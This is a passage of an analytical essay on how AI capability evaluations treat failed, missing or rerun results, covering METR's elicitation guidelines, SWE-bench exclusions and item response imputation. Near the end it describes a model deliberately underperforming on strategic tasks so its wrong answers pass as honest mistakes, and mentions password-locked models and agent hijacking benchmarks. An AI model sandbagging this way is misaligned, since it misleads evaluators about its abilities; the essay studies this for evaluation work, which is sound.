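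This check is weaker than it looks. The models ran at temperature 0 and nearly always repeated their answers, so filling a gap with the most common answer gives almost the same average as leaving it out. The researchers also filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps. The other 1,140 presumably come from the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer in any of its 30 attempts at a question (38 × 30 = 1,140), so there was no common answer to copy. All 38 cases came from four models, so the check seems to have skipped the gaps most likely to affect the comparison.

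### When it is too late to rerun

Evaluators can replace a failed run only while they can still recreate the original conditions. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection built on Inspect. They found that for 110 of them, the published evidence was not enough to recheck the reported results.

One of the 110 consists of 78 hacking tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string. According to its documentation, two runs have complete scores and a third, with a Gemini model, stopped after 42 tasks. Qin and Tong reject both leaving out the 36 unfinished tasks and counting them as zeros, because exclusion "changes eligibility while zero-filling invents failures". If they were counted as zeros, Gemini couldn't have scored above 54%, even with a perfect record on the other 42. If they were left out, the evaluator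 would be comparing a score on 42 tasks with two scores on 78, and the 42 might be easier.

Comparing all three runs on the same 42 tasks would avoid both problems, but the documentation doesn't include results for individual tasks. Qin and Tong point out that a new run wouldn't recover them, because it would use today's models and tools and so produce new evidence. They ask evaluators to publish a table of results for every task, with missing results marked. This is more useful than just a count of exclusions, because readers can choose which tasks to compare.

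AgentDojo, another benchmark in their study, measures how often attackers succeed in hijacking an agent. The published figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash is 20.8% (131 successful attacks in 629 runs), but the rate over all its available runs is 14.1% (134 in 949). The 320 additional runs contained only three successful attacks, so leaving them out makes the model look considerably easier to hijack.

### The 23 missing problems of SWE-bench Verified

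Excluding tasks is less of a concern when the reasons have nothing to do with the model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. This was fairly common, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it fixed the rest and ran all 500 for later models. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because their tests need network access.

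If a model solves a share $p$ of the 477 problems, its score on all 500 must lie between

$$\frac{477p}{500} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{477p+23}{500}.$$

A model that solved 334 of the 477 problems would have a published score of 70.0%. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. This range is always 4.6 percentage points wide, whatever the published score. Both extremes are unlikely. If the model solved about half of the missing problems, the published score would be too high by about 0.9 points.

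An error of that size matters little when models are ten points apart, but scores on this benchmark later moved closer together. As of 1 September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. Only four problems out of 500 separate the first from the third, so 23 missing problems could easily change their order. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had already called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores have saturated.

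### Failures that fall on hard tasks

Retries reduce the number of missing runs, but they don't necessarily reduce the error that exclusion makes when those runs fall on hard tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. On 90 of them, each attempt has a 20% chance of ending in a random server error, and the model solves 60% of these tasks when no error occurs. On the ten hardest tasks, the model always runs out of time and would have failed anyway. Without server errors, its success rate across all 100 tasks is therefore 54%. The first pass loses about 28 runs, 18 to random errors and ten to timeouts, and excluding them gives a score of 60%. Three retries clear nearly all the random errors, but excluding the ten remaining timeouts still gives a score of 60%.

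The missing share has dropped from 28% to 10%, so the result looks more trustworthy, but the score is still six points too high. Scoring the missing runs as zero would have given 43% after the first pass and 54%, the correct figure, after the retries. Runs that still fail after several retries often have a systematic cause, so the evaluator should check which tasks they come from before excluding them.

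Retrying timeouts can also inflate the score on a single task. Suppose a model answers a puzzle quickly in half of its attempts and is right in 80% of those. In the other half it reasons at length and would be right 40% of the time, but it hits the time limit first. With enough time it would solve the puzzle in 60% of all attempts. An evaluator who retries until an answer arrives sees only the quick answers and measures 80%. Raising the time limit avoids this bias. If the limit is part of the setting under test, the timeout should count as a failure.

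Leaving out failed runs is safer in a comparison if every model is scored on the same tasks. For one of its statistical tests, beam does not accept a table with gaps and suggests using only the methods and datasets with complete results. But this can discard many tasks, as the scattered blanks in *The LALA Benchmark* showed, and it describes performance only on the tasks that remain. When a model has lost a large share of its runs, it may be better to publish no score, as Epstein did with Qwen 3.8 27B.

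### Reruns chosen after seeing the result

Evaluators can also inflate a score by rerunning failures more readily than successes. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, so it solves about 100. The evaluator looks through the 100 or so failures, finds signs of technical problems in half of them, and reruns those 50. About 25 now succeed, which raises the score from about 50% to about 62.5%.

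The model has not changed. If the problem was a harmless delay that affected half of all runs, about 50 of the successful runs had it too, but the evaluator had no reason to look at them. If they had rerun those too, about 25 would have failed the second time and the score would have stayed at 50%.

| Runs repeated once | Failures that become successes | Successes that become failures | Reported score |
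|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Half of the failures | 25 | 0 | 62.5% |
| All of the failures | 50 | 0 | 75% |
| Half of the failures and half of the successes | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The size of the error depends on how much results vary between identical runs. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model solves task $i$, and let $r$ be the share of failures that the evaluator reruns once. The expected score rises by $r$ times the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Two identical runs disagree on a task with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so if $d$ is the average rate of disagreement, the inflation is

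$$\frac{r\,d}{2}.$$

In the table, $d$ is 50%, and rerunning half of the failures adds 12.5 points. In a repeat run of one model on AusClinBench, Epstein found that 276 of 284 results agreed, so $d$ was about 2.8% and rerunning every failure once would add only about 1.4 points. The risk is greater for agents on long tasks, where a small early difference can decide the outcome.

Automatic retries largely avoid this problem if they respond only to error messages and not to wrong answers. The risk arises when someone decides which runs were faulty after seeing the scores. To guard against this, evaluators can list the errors that justify a rerun before they start, and have someone who can't see the scores decide unclear cases. They should apply the same rule to successful runs and keep the new result even if it is worse. After rewriting nine AusClinBench questions, Epstein similarly made every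 model answer them again, including models that had answered correctly the first time.

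## The view that fixable failures should be repaired and credited

Rerunning a failed attempt helps when the fault was temporary. If the model refuses the task or the scaffold cuts off the instructions, the next attempt will probably fail in the same way unless the evaluator removes the obstacle first. This is especially important when assessing risk, because the users of concern, and people who might steal the model, would remove the obstacle too.

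METR made this case in its March 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation. The guidelines aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. One reason is that someone who steals the model, works for its developer or downloads it after an open release can retrain it. Another is that the many users of a widely used model will try different prompts and tools, and an evaluator can't easily predict what they will find. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to cheat by adjusting the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability.

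According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found that elicitation can produce gains comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computation in training. But an evaluator may have only a few weeks with a model, while its users will have years. METR therefore proposed that evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at why runs still fail, and correct the score for failures that more work would easily fix.

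### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

Basic elicitation includes training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, run commands, see their output and keep track of a long task. If it is worse than older models at basics like these, something is probably wrong with the setup. An evaluator who has several versions of the model or scaffold should use the one that performs best.

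METR sorts the failures that remain into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | What distinguishes it | Examples | Treatment on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | It has nothing to do with underlying ability, and an easy fix works on almost any task | An ethical refusal; a bug that truncates the instructions; an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of tokens left | Repair it or credit the run |
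| Real | It has no obvious fix, and more elicitation may not help | Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept; trouble using information from earlier in the task | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause problems on others | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out; a browsing tool that misreads certain websites | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it beforehand and leave what remains |

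Bugs, such as a broken grader, a crashed machine or an incorrect time limit, always count as spurious failures. So do failures caused by missing facts that the evaluator could add to every prompt, such as today's date. If the model lacks a fact that only one task requires, the failure is real.

Failures that look similar can be of different kinds. METR calls a failure spurious when a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, because a general instruction might correct it, but real when the model's estimates of how many tokens an approach will use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It treats a browser's failure to display part of a page as a tradeoff rather than a bug when the repair would be extra code for that one page. To identify spurious habits, METR asks whether an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, whether GPT-4 could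 learn to recognise it, and whether it recurs mostly in the same direction.

The evaluator first works on a development set, made up of tasks that don't count towards the final score. They fix or patch every spurious failure there and try to reduce other failures. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major kinds of failure, or with the five most important causes if new kinds keep appearing. Then they run the agent on a separate test set. For each spurious failure there, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the mistake and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

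Keeping the development tasks separate from the test tasks prevents the evaluator from fitting the agent to the tasks that decide its score. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR co-founder Beth Barnes told Daniel Filan that a prompt that helps across a wide range of tasks is fair, because anyone could use it all the time, but that hints for a particular task need more care. Ideally, she said, the test tasks should differ from the development tasks about as much as the real activity differs from the test tasks.

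Because evaluators have so much freedom, the guidelines forbid them from using exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and METR would treat a significant drop as evidence of gaming. The conditions for overturning a suspicious success are stricter. The evaluator should change and rerun such a task only if the code has a clear bug, or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier.

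These rules do not prevent overestimates. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, rerunning half of the failures raised the score from 50% to 62.5%, although the model hadn't changed. If an evaluator wrongly blamed those 50 failures on technical problems and credited them all as successes, the score would be 75%. Errors of that size would make a ranking useless, but an evaluator whose main fear is missing a dangerous ability may prefer them to an underestimate.

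METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation under these rules, and that no experiment had confirmed that the three kinds of failure form natural groups or respond to elicitation as expected.

### What happens to one refusal

Suppose an agent has to break into a practice server and retrieve a password. After twenty steps it has found the weakness, but then it writes that it can't help with hacking and stops. The grader finds no password and records a zero.

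Under the 2024 guidelines, the evaluator reads the transcript and writes down why the run failed. Ethical refusals count as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove them. If the agent had also refused tasks in the development set, the evaluator should have fixed this before the test. If the problem is new, the evaluator has a choice:

- They can train the model not to refuse and start the task again. This shows whether the agent can complete the task when it tries, but it requires access to fine-tuning.
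- They can delete the refusal, let the model choose its twenty-first step again and continue. This keeps the progress already made, though an evaluator who picks among several possible steps may give the agent some unintended help.
- They can count the run as a success. This takes no further work, but it assumes that an agent that had found the weakness would also have retrieved the password.

If a bug cut an instruction short, repairing the code and starting the run again would usually be best. The guidelines allow crediting such a run, but that is hard to defend because the agent never saw the complete task.

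Crediting errs in the opposite direction from zero-filling. Let $m$ now be the share of runs with spurious failures, and $q$ the share of those that would have become successes after a repair. Crediting all of them overstates the repaired score by

$$m(1-q).$$

Zero-filling understates it by $mq$, as before, so crediting is closer only when $q$ is above one half.

### Ten patched runs of GPT-4o

In 2024, METR tried out its classification on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 77 tasks. Annotators identified the most consequential mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs.

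METR then repaired one kind of mistake by hand. In ten failed runs across five tasks, the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. METR rewound each run to that point, sampled several next actions and chose the first one without the mistake. It repeated this whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded, so counting all ten as successes would have included six that failed even after the repair.

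Three of the six remaining failures occurred because the agent kept repeating nearly the same action until its tokens ran out. The guidelines also list repetitive behaviour as spurious, so an evaluator who followed them strictly would have patched these runs again. If all of these patches had worked, the total would have risen to seven.

The experiment is too small to give a general value for $q$. With four successes in ten, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The ten runs also weren't a random sample, since METR chose an easily patched mistake on tasks where spurious failures were known to be likely. But the result shows how much the scoring of spurious failures can matter. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail spuriously and the agent succeeds in 40 of the others. If four in ten repairs work, the repaired score is 48%. Crediting all 20 gives 60%, scoring them as zero gives 40%,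 and leaving them out gives 50%, which happens to be closest to the repaired score.

METR averaged GPT-4o's runs to get its overall score, excluding the runs that broke for reasons unrelated to the agent, which were fewer than 3% of the total. It used the patching experiment as a sign of how much the score might rise with better elicitation, but didn't add any credit to the score itself.

### Practice since 2024

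METR still repairs fixable failures but no longer appears to credit them as successes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it now measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR still uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model on each test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens, but the procedure has no step for counting a failed run as a success.

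The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what METR does when it finds faults after the test. While reviewing failed runs, METR identified seven problematic tasks, of a kind that assumed abilities the agent's setup didn't provide or gave ambiguous instructions. The 2024 guidelines would have called these task bugs and required a correction. METR instead kept its main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and reported separately that the figure rose to 3 hours 28 minutes without the seven tasks. It called this procedure "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. The same exclusion raised the time horizon of GPT-5, an earlier model, by about as much (28%), so the comparison between the two hardly changed. (METR also changes scores in the other direction, by marking clear cases of cheating as failures.)

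Choosing a scaffold beforehand can matter more than correcting the score afterwards. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold. The task sets weren't identical, but an evaluator who had tried only the Codex scaffold would probably have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

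Newer guidance from public institutes focuses on how to run and document such experiments. In a checklist, UK AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. Researchers also record failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute uses elicitation to represent malicious actors with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Evaluators can then make "a moderate amount of further elicitation" more precise by specifying whose effort they mean.

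In a July 2026 document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detailed advice on splitting the data. It recommends setting aside two to five items for first experiments, using 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. It also advises evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. When they find a problem, they should decide whether to rerun the affected part.

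Such a split makes the final score less precise. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use three for first experiments, 75 for tuning and 22 for the score. If the model answers half of the 22 correctly, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points for all 100. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and evaluators can use a smaller share of a large benchmark for tuning. Its document doesn't fully cover tests of agents, and refers evaluators to METR's protocol and other sources for these.

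The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that there is no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals, and recommends studying the logs instead. METR's view that refusals are easy to remove depends on access to fine-tuning, which outside evaluators often lack. METR lacked that access when it tested an early version of GPT-4, and Barnes told Filan that this was a large part of why METR corrected mistakes by hand. METR also had a person act as the model's web browser, following fixed rules, because it expected developers to build better browsing tools soon.

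### Judgement, overstatement and labour

Two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a failure is easy to fix. METR's *Resources*, a page that accompanied the guidelines, acknowledges that misclassified failures can make the final estimate too low or too high. To limit such errors, the guidelines let an outside reviewer read the transcripts and check the explanation for every run the evaluator counted as a failure. They also suggest trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, or on one trained to hide its ability until it sees a password.

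A reviewer can catch careless labels, but calling a failure "easily fixable" is a prediction until someone fixes it. METR got at least one such prediction right. Early GPT-4 often referred to text that wasn't in front of it, and METR corrected this by hand because it expected fine-tuning to fix the problem. Barnes told Filan that later models had generally stopped doing it. She was less sure how easily training could fix false statements that a model makes because it misjudges how much it knows.

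Defenders of crediting can accept that it overstates ability and use it as a quick check. Suppose a company has decided to restrict any model that solves at least half of 100 dangerous tasks. A model solves 30, and ten of its other runs failed spuriously. Even with full credit it reaches only 40, so the evaluator can skip the repairs and report that these ten failures don't affect the decision. If 25 runs had failed spuriously, full credit would give 55, and the evaluator would need to repair and rerun them before recommending restrictions, because the company could otherwise restrict a model that can't solve half the tasks.

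Barnes described a similar use of patches in METR's test of early GPT-4. When the evaluators helped the model past one obstacle, it tended to fail at another. She agreed with Filan that this gave a soft upper bound, because the model remained far from dangerous even with some help. Patching a failure is more informative than crediting the run, because the evaluator sees what happens after the first obstacle.

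The procedure takes a lot of work. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete it within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures during the test might take much labour. Under the guidelines, evaluators should explain in writing every test run that falls short of the best possible score. If half of 1,000 runs fell short and each took 15 minutes to read, reading them would take 125 hours. However, a few fixes may cover many runs, because failures tend to cluster. In METR's evaluation of GPT-4o, five types of mistake accounted for about 74% of the failures. Language models can help sort transcripts, though the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check a sample of the models' labels against human judgements.

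### How much elicitation is enough

A successful run proves that a model can do a task in some setting, but no number of failed attempts rules out success with a better prompt or scaffold. A low score is weak evidence of inability if it was still rising when testing ended. METR faced this problem in 2024 when it tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. They did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. Small changes to the scaffold had produced substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

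Under METR's guidelines, evaluators only have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, not prove that no better method exists. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR noted that it hadn't verified this independently.

Barnes thought an evaluator could get stronger evidence by fine-tuning the model on examples of a skill that the dangerous task requires, such as recognising when a strategy has failed. If the model still couldn't learn the skill, that would be a better reason to think the task was out of reach. She told Filan that models usually learn from such data if there is enough of it. But she also said that after GPT-4's release, the public found fewer abilities that METR had missed than METR had forecast.

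*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes making a comparison instead of searching for an absolute limit. In one form of the problem, which Redwood calls *human-bounding elicitation*, a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and the evaluator asks whether the team has at least as much labour and skill as those people. If 100 full-time contractors can't get a model to help with an attack, a few isolated terrorists with less skill probably can't either. The same test would be much weaker evidence about what the whole open-source community could achieve.

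A model's own behaviour can also mislead testers. Redwood Research uses the term *generalization-bounding elicitation* for attempts to find abilities that a model doesn't show in testing but might show in use. A general reluctance to do harm would probably appear in many situations, so training that includes some dangerous tasks should remove it. This supports METR's treatment of refusals as spurious failures. But a model that deliberately underperformed might do so only on a few strategically important tasks, and training on other tasks could leave that behaviour intact. If its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes, an evaluator using METR's categories would classify them as real failures and not credit them.

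Both forms of elicitation are easier to judge when the model and its surroundings stay the same. An old result becomes less reliable as scaffolds and training methods improve. Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation periodically and forecasting how capabilities may grow. A developer can respond to a worrying new result while the model is still on its own secure servers, but it can't withdraw the model after a theft or an open release. An evaluation made before an open release therefore needs a safety margin for improvements that others may discover later.

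## The view that missing results should be estimated with a statistical model

Reruns and repairs require access to the model. An evaluator may have lost that access, or may be working with someone else's published results, but can still use the valid runs. If a model solved most of the easy tasks and crashed on all the hard ones, its results on the easy tasks give a rough idea of its ability, and other models' results show how much harder the remaining tasks are. Combining the two lets the evaluator predict each missing result instead of recording a zero or leaving a gap.

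This model-based imputation aims at the full rate, the score without the failures, and has no role in measuring as-run performance.

### Ability, difficulty and a ten-task example

The usual tools come from educational testing, where pupils skip questions and often receive different booklets. In *item response theory*, an item is a single question or task. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

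$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

Suppose a benchmark has six easy tasks with a difficulty of −1 and four hard tasks with a difficulty of +1. An AI model solves four of the six easy tasks, and all four of its runs on the hard tasks crash. The best estimate of its ability is the value at which the formula gives the observed success rate of two thirds on the easy tasks:

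$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+1)}}=\frac{2}{3}, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta=\ln 2-1\approx-0.31.$$

On a hard task, this ability is 1.31 units below the difficulty, giving a 21% chance of success. The four hard tasks add 0.85 expected successes to the four observed ones, for an imputed score of 48.5%. Zero-filling would give 40%. Excluding the hard tasks would give 67%, because that amounts to assuming the model would have done as well on them as on the easy ones.

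The evaluator has to learn how difficult the hard tasks are from other AI models that completed them. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, adding more AI models improved the estimates of the items' properties, and adding more items improved the estimates of the models' abilities. A new benchmark that only three models have taken is therefore a poor basis for estimating missing results, even if it has many tasks.

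Human judgements of difficulty are an unreliable substitute for estimates based on models' results. Qu and colleagues used results from 140 models to estimate the difficulty of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Their estimates mostly rose with the difficulty levels that people had assigned, though not in every subject. The relationship was weak on GPQA-Diamond, according to *New Report*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of work done there.

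Many analysts use the two-parameter model, which multiplies $\theta-b$ by a discrimination parameter $a$. When $a$ is large, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. But the model still treats ability as a single number. If the six easy tasks test arithmetic and the four hard ones test hacking, the calculation still gives 21%, and that figure may be worthless. Qu and colleagues list the assumption of a single ability as a limitation of their own method, since broad benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro may draw on several.

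### Why one filled value is not enough

The imputed score of 48.5% looks as precise as a score from ten valid runs, but it is based on only six. The 95% confidence interval for the model's ability extends from about −2.0 to 1.4. The chance of solving a hard task is 5% at the low end and 60% at the high end, which gives imputed scores of 42% and 64%. Even if the evaluator knew that this chance was exactly 21%, they still wouldn't know whether the model would have solved none, one or two of the hard tasks.

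An evaluator who writes 0.21 into each gap and then computes a standard error as if all ten results were real ignores both kinds of uncertainty. *Multiple imputation* preserves them. The evaluator makes several completed copies of the results. For each copy they draw a plausible ability at random, calculate the chance of success on each missing task, and mark the task as solved or failed at random with that chance. Five copies of the example might look like this:

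| Copy | Ability drawn | Chance on a hard task | Hard tasks marked as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 13% | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 35% | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | −0.3 | 21% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | −1.4 | 8% | 0 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 40% | 2 | 60% |

The average score is 50%. To find its uncertainty from $M$ copies, statisticians use a rule that also goes back to Donald Rubin:

$$T = W + \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)B.$$

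Here $B$ is the variance of the score across the completed copies, and $W$ is the average variance within each copy. If the evaluator only wants the score on these ten runs, a completed copy has no sampling error, so $W$ is zero. In the table $B$ is 100, which makes $T$ equal to 120 and the standard error about 11 points. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new tasks has to add $W$. If each missing result is filled in only once, there are no copies to compare, so the calculation leaves out $B$ and the standard error includes no uncertainty from the missing results.

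### Failures that depend on ability

The ten-task example assumes that, among the hard tasks, crashes were unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded. The same assumption often fails in school tests, because weaker pupils may skip more questions.

Statisticians have responded with joint models, which give each test-taker a second trait, the *response propensity* $\xi$. It measures how readily someone gives any answer at all. The chance that a test-taker answers item $i$ is

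$$P(\text{answers } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi-\beta_i)}},$$

where $\beta_i$ is higher for items that people tend to skip. The statistician fits this formula together with the one for correct answers and estimates how strongly ability and propensity are correlated. If able pupils also tend to answer more questions, a long row of blanks lowers a pupil's estimated ability somewhat, although no single blank counts as a wrong answer. If the correlation is zero, the blanks say nothing about ability and the statistician can ignore them.

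*An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) presents a joint model that distinguishes questions a pupil skipped from questions at the end that the pupil never reached. In simulations, the model estimated the questions' properties more accurately than dropping incomplete records did. In AI evaluations, a refusal resembles a skipped question, while the hacking tasks that remained when the Gemini run stopped partway resemble questions never reached.

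Joint models still assume *latent ignorability*, which means that among test-takers with the same ability and the same propensity to answer, an answer that would have been right is as likely to be missing as one that would have been wrong. This assumption is false when a pupil tries a question, fails to solve it and moves on.

A more general approach, the Mislevy-Wu model, allows for such pupils. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, shows how to fill in a missing answer under it by Bayes' rule. Let $p_i$ be the predicted chance of success on item $i$, and let $k$ be the chance that a would-be success goes missing divided by the chance that a would-be failure does. Robitzsch's formula then simplifies to

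$$q_i=\frac{k\,p_i}{k\,p_i+1-p_i}.$$

With $k=1$, the missing answer has the same chance of being right as the item response model predicts, which is latent ignorability. With $k=0$, only wrong answers go missing, so $q_i$ is zero and zero-filling is correct. In the ten-task example, if would-be successes were half as likely to crash as would-be failures, the chance on each hard task would fall from 21% to about 12% and the imputed score from 48.5% to 44.8%. (This holds the ability estimate fixed. A full analysis would revise it too, since the crashes would then carry some information about ability.)

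### The dispute over PISA

People have long argued about the right value of $k$ for PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Dai (2021) reports that average omission rates in PISA 2018 ranged from 3.57% to 7.42% across parts of the test. In a 2013 American mathematics test for fourth-graders, an average of 2.65% of answers to multiple-choice questions were missing, but 38% were missing for one question that required a written answer.

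PISA marks skipped questions as wrong. Since 2015 it has made an exception for questions at the end that a pupil didn't reach, and instead uses the share of such questions as a predictor in its statistical model. In a 2021 article in *Science*, Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier objected that PISA's scores mix pupils' ability with how they take tests, in ways that differ between pupils. They wanted a measure of ability separate from working speed and skipped questions. According to a news release from Freie Universität Berlin, where Pohl works, country rankings can change depending on which aspects of pupils' behaviour get the most weight.

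Robitzsch defends scoring missing answers as wrong. Critics had shown in simulations that this gives biased results, but he points out that their simulated pupils skipped questions regardless of whether they would have got them right. If the simulated pupils omit only questions they would have got wrong, every other treatment is biased. Pohl and Becker (2020), on the other side of the debate, reached a compatible result in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*. In their simulations, scoring omissions as wrong and using a joint model were each unbiased only when pupils omitted answers for particular reasons.

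Since simulations can't settle how real pupils behave, Robitzsch turned to the PISA 2018 mathematics results. In most countries, scoring missing answers as wrong fitted the data better than a joint model with latent ignorability did. The Mislevy-Wu model, which includes both as special cases, also fitted better than the joint model. Whether an answer was missing depended on whether it would have been right, and this dependence was much stronger for questions that required a written answer than for multiple-choice questions. (One compromise that Robitzsch describes gives a missing multiple-choice answer the credit that a random guess would earn, which is a quarter of a point with four options, and a missing written answer nothing.)

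The choice can change a ranking. Robitzsch (2023), in *Nonignorable Consequences of (Partially) Ignoring Missing Item Responses*, compared four countries in PIRLS 2011, a reading test for primary schools, with Austria's average fixed at 500:

| Treatment of missing answers | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | 537.5 | 488.7 | 540.3 |
| Ignored | 534.2 | 492.4 | 523.4 |
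| Joint model | 534.9 | 492.5 | 524.8 |

The Netherlands leads Germany by about three points if missing answers count as wrong, but trails by about ten if they are ignored or handled with the joint model, presumably because Dutch pupils left fewer questions blank. The joint model is more complex than ignoring the blanks, but changes no country's score by more than 1.4 points in comparison.

Robitzsch's conclusion gives little weight to model fit and more to validity. He objects to any treatment of missing answers that lets a country raise its score by telling pupils to skip questions they find hard. The same objection applies to AI rankings. Item response models correct for the difficulty of declined tasks, which removes much of the gain from avoiding hard ones. But if an AI model declines only the tasks it would have failed, imputation still gives it partial credit for each of them.

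But we can't use the PISA data to set $k$ for AI evaluations. A pupil who skips a question has usually read it, and decides to skip it based on what they thought of it. The value of $k$ should be close to 1 for requests that a server rejects, while timeouts are more like skipped questions.

According to Frey et al., in *Response Time-Based Treatment of Omitted Responses*, hardly any testing programmes used joint models in practice. They cite work showing that two common assumptions, a single response propensity and a bell-shaped distribution of both traits, could be wrong, and that a more realistic distribution can change which treatment of missing answers looks best.

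### Item response models for language models

Evaluations of language models collect far more data per test-taker than school tests do, but usually have far fewer test-takers. Qu and colleagues checked whether item response estimates stay accurate under these conditions when results are missing. They simulated 1,000 models that each answer 1,000 items, deleted some of the answers, and compared their own fitting algorithm with existing ones over 50 repetitions.

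When answers were deleted completely at random, at rates from zero to 80%, most of the algorithms gave similarly accurate estimates, which got worse as more answers were deleted. The results were similar when answers were more likely to be missing for models and items later in the table. This second pattern counts as *missing at random* because the position of every answer is known. The new algorithm's main advantage was speed. In the completely random case, it ran up to 50 times faster than the others.

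To create data *missing not at random*, Qu and colleagues deleted every wrong answer to some items. The widely used package mirt then failed to produce any estimates. They report that their own algorithm still ranked models and items well and estimated the underlying scores accurately.

That result supports imputation less than it seems to. The ranking can survive because the untouched items still separate strong models from weak ones. But only correct answers remain on the affected items, so a statistical model fitted to the remaining data will make these items look very easy and predict that the deleted answers were correct, when all of them were wrong. Zero-filling would have recovered each model's accuracy exactly. Deleting only wrong answers also simulates a safety filter poorly, because a filter would block some correct answers too. And because the simulations compare algorithms with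 each other, they don't show how often imputation beats zero-filling or exclusion.

NIST has made a more general case for statistical models in AI evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied *generalised linear mixed models* to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The simplest model of this kind closely resembles the Rasch formula. It gives each language model its own ability and treats the difficulties of the questions as random draws from a common distribution, which the statistician estimates along with the other parameters.

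Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, the success rate on the fixed set of questions, from *generalised accuracy*, the success rate on all the questions that might have been included. If the target is generalised accuracy, the questions are already a sample, and losing ten of them at random makes that sample slightly smaller. If the target is benchmark accuracy, those ten questions are part of what the evaluator set out to measure, and someone has to supply or assume their results. Losing the ten hardest questions biases either estimate unless the analysis accounts for difficulty.

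On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed models had narrower confidence intervals. NIST says that this precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

Mixed models also estimate how much results vary between questions and between attempts at the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one on word problems about simple tables and the other on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Results for any single question were more consistent on the table task. An evaluator who loses one of five attempts at a table question can therefore predict its result fairly well from the other four, but the same prediction would be less reliable for a question about a logical argument.

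### When a whole benchmark is missing

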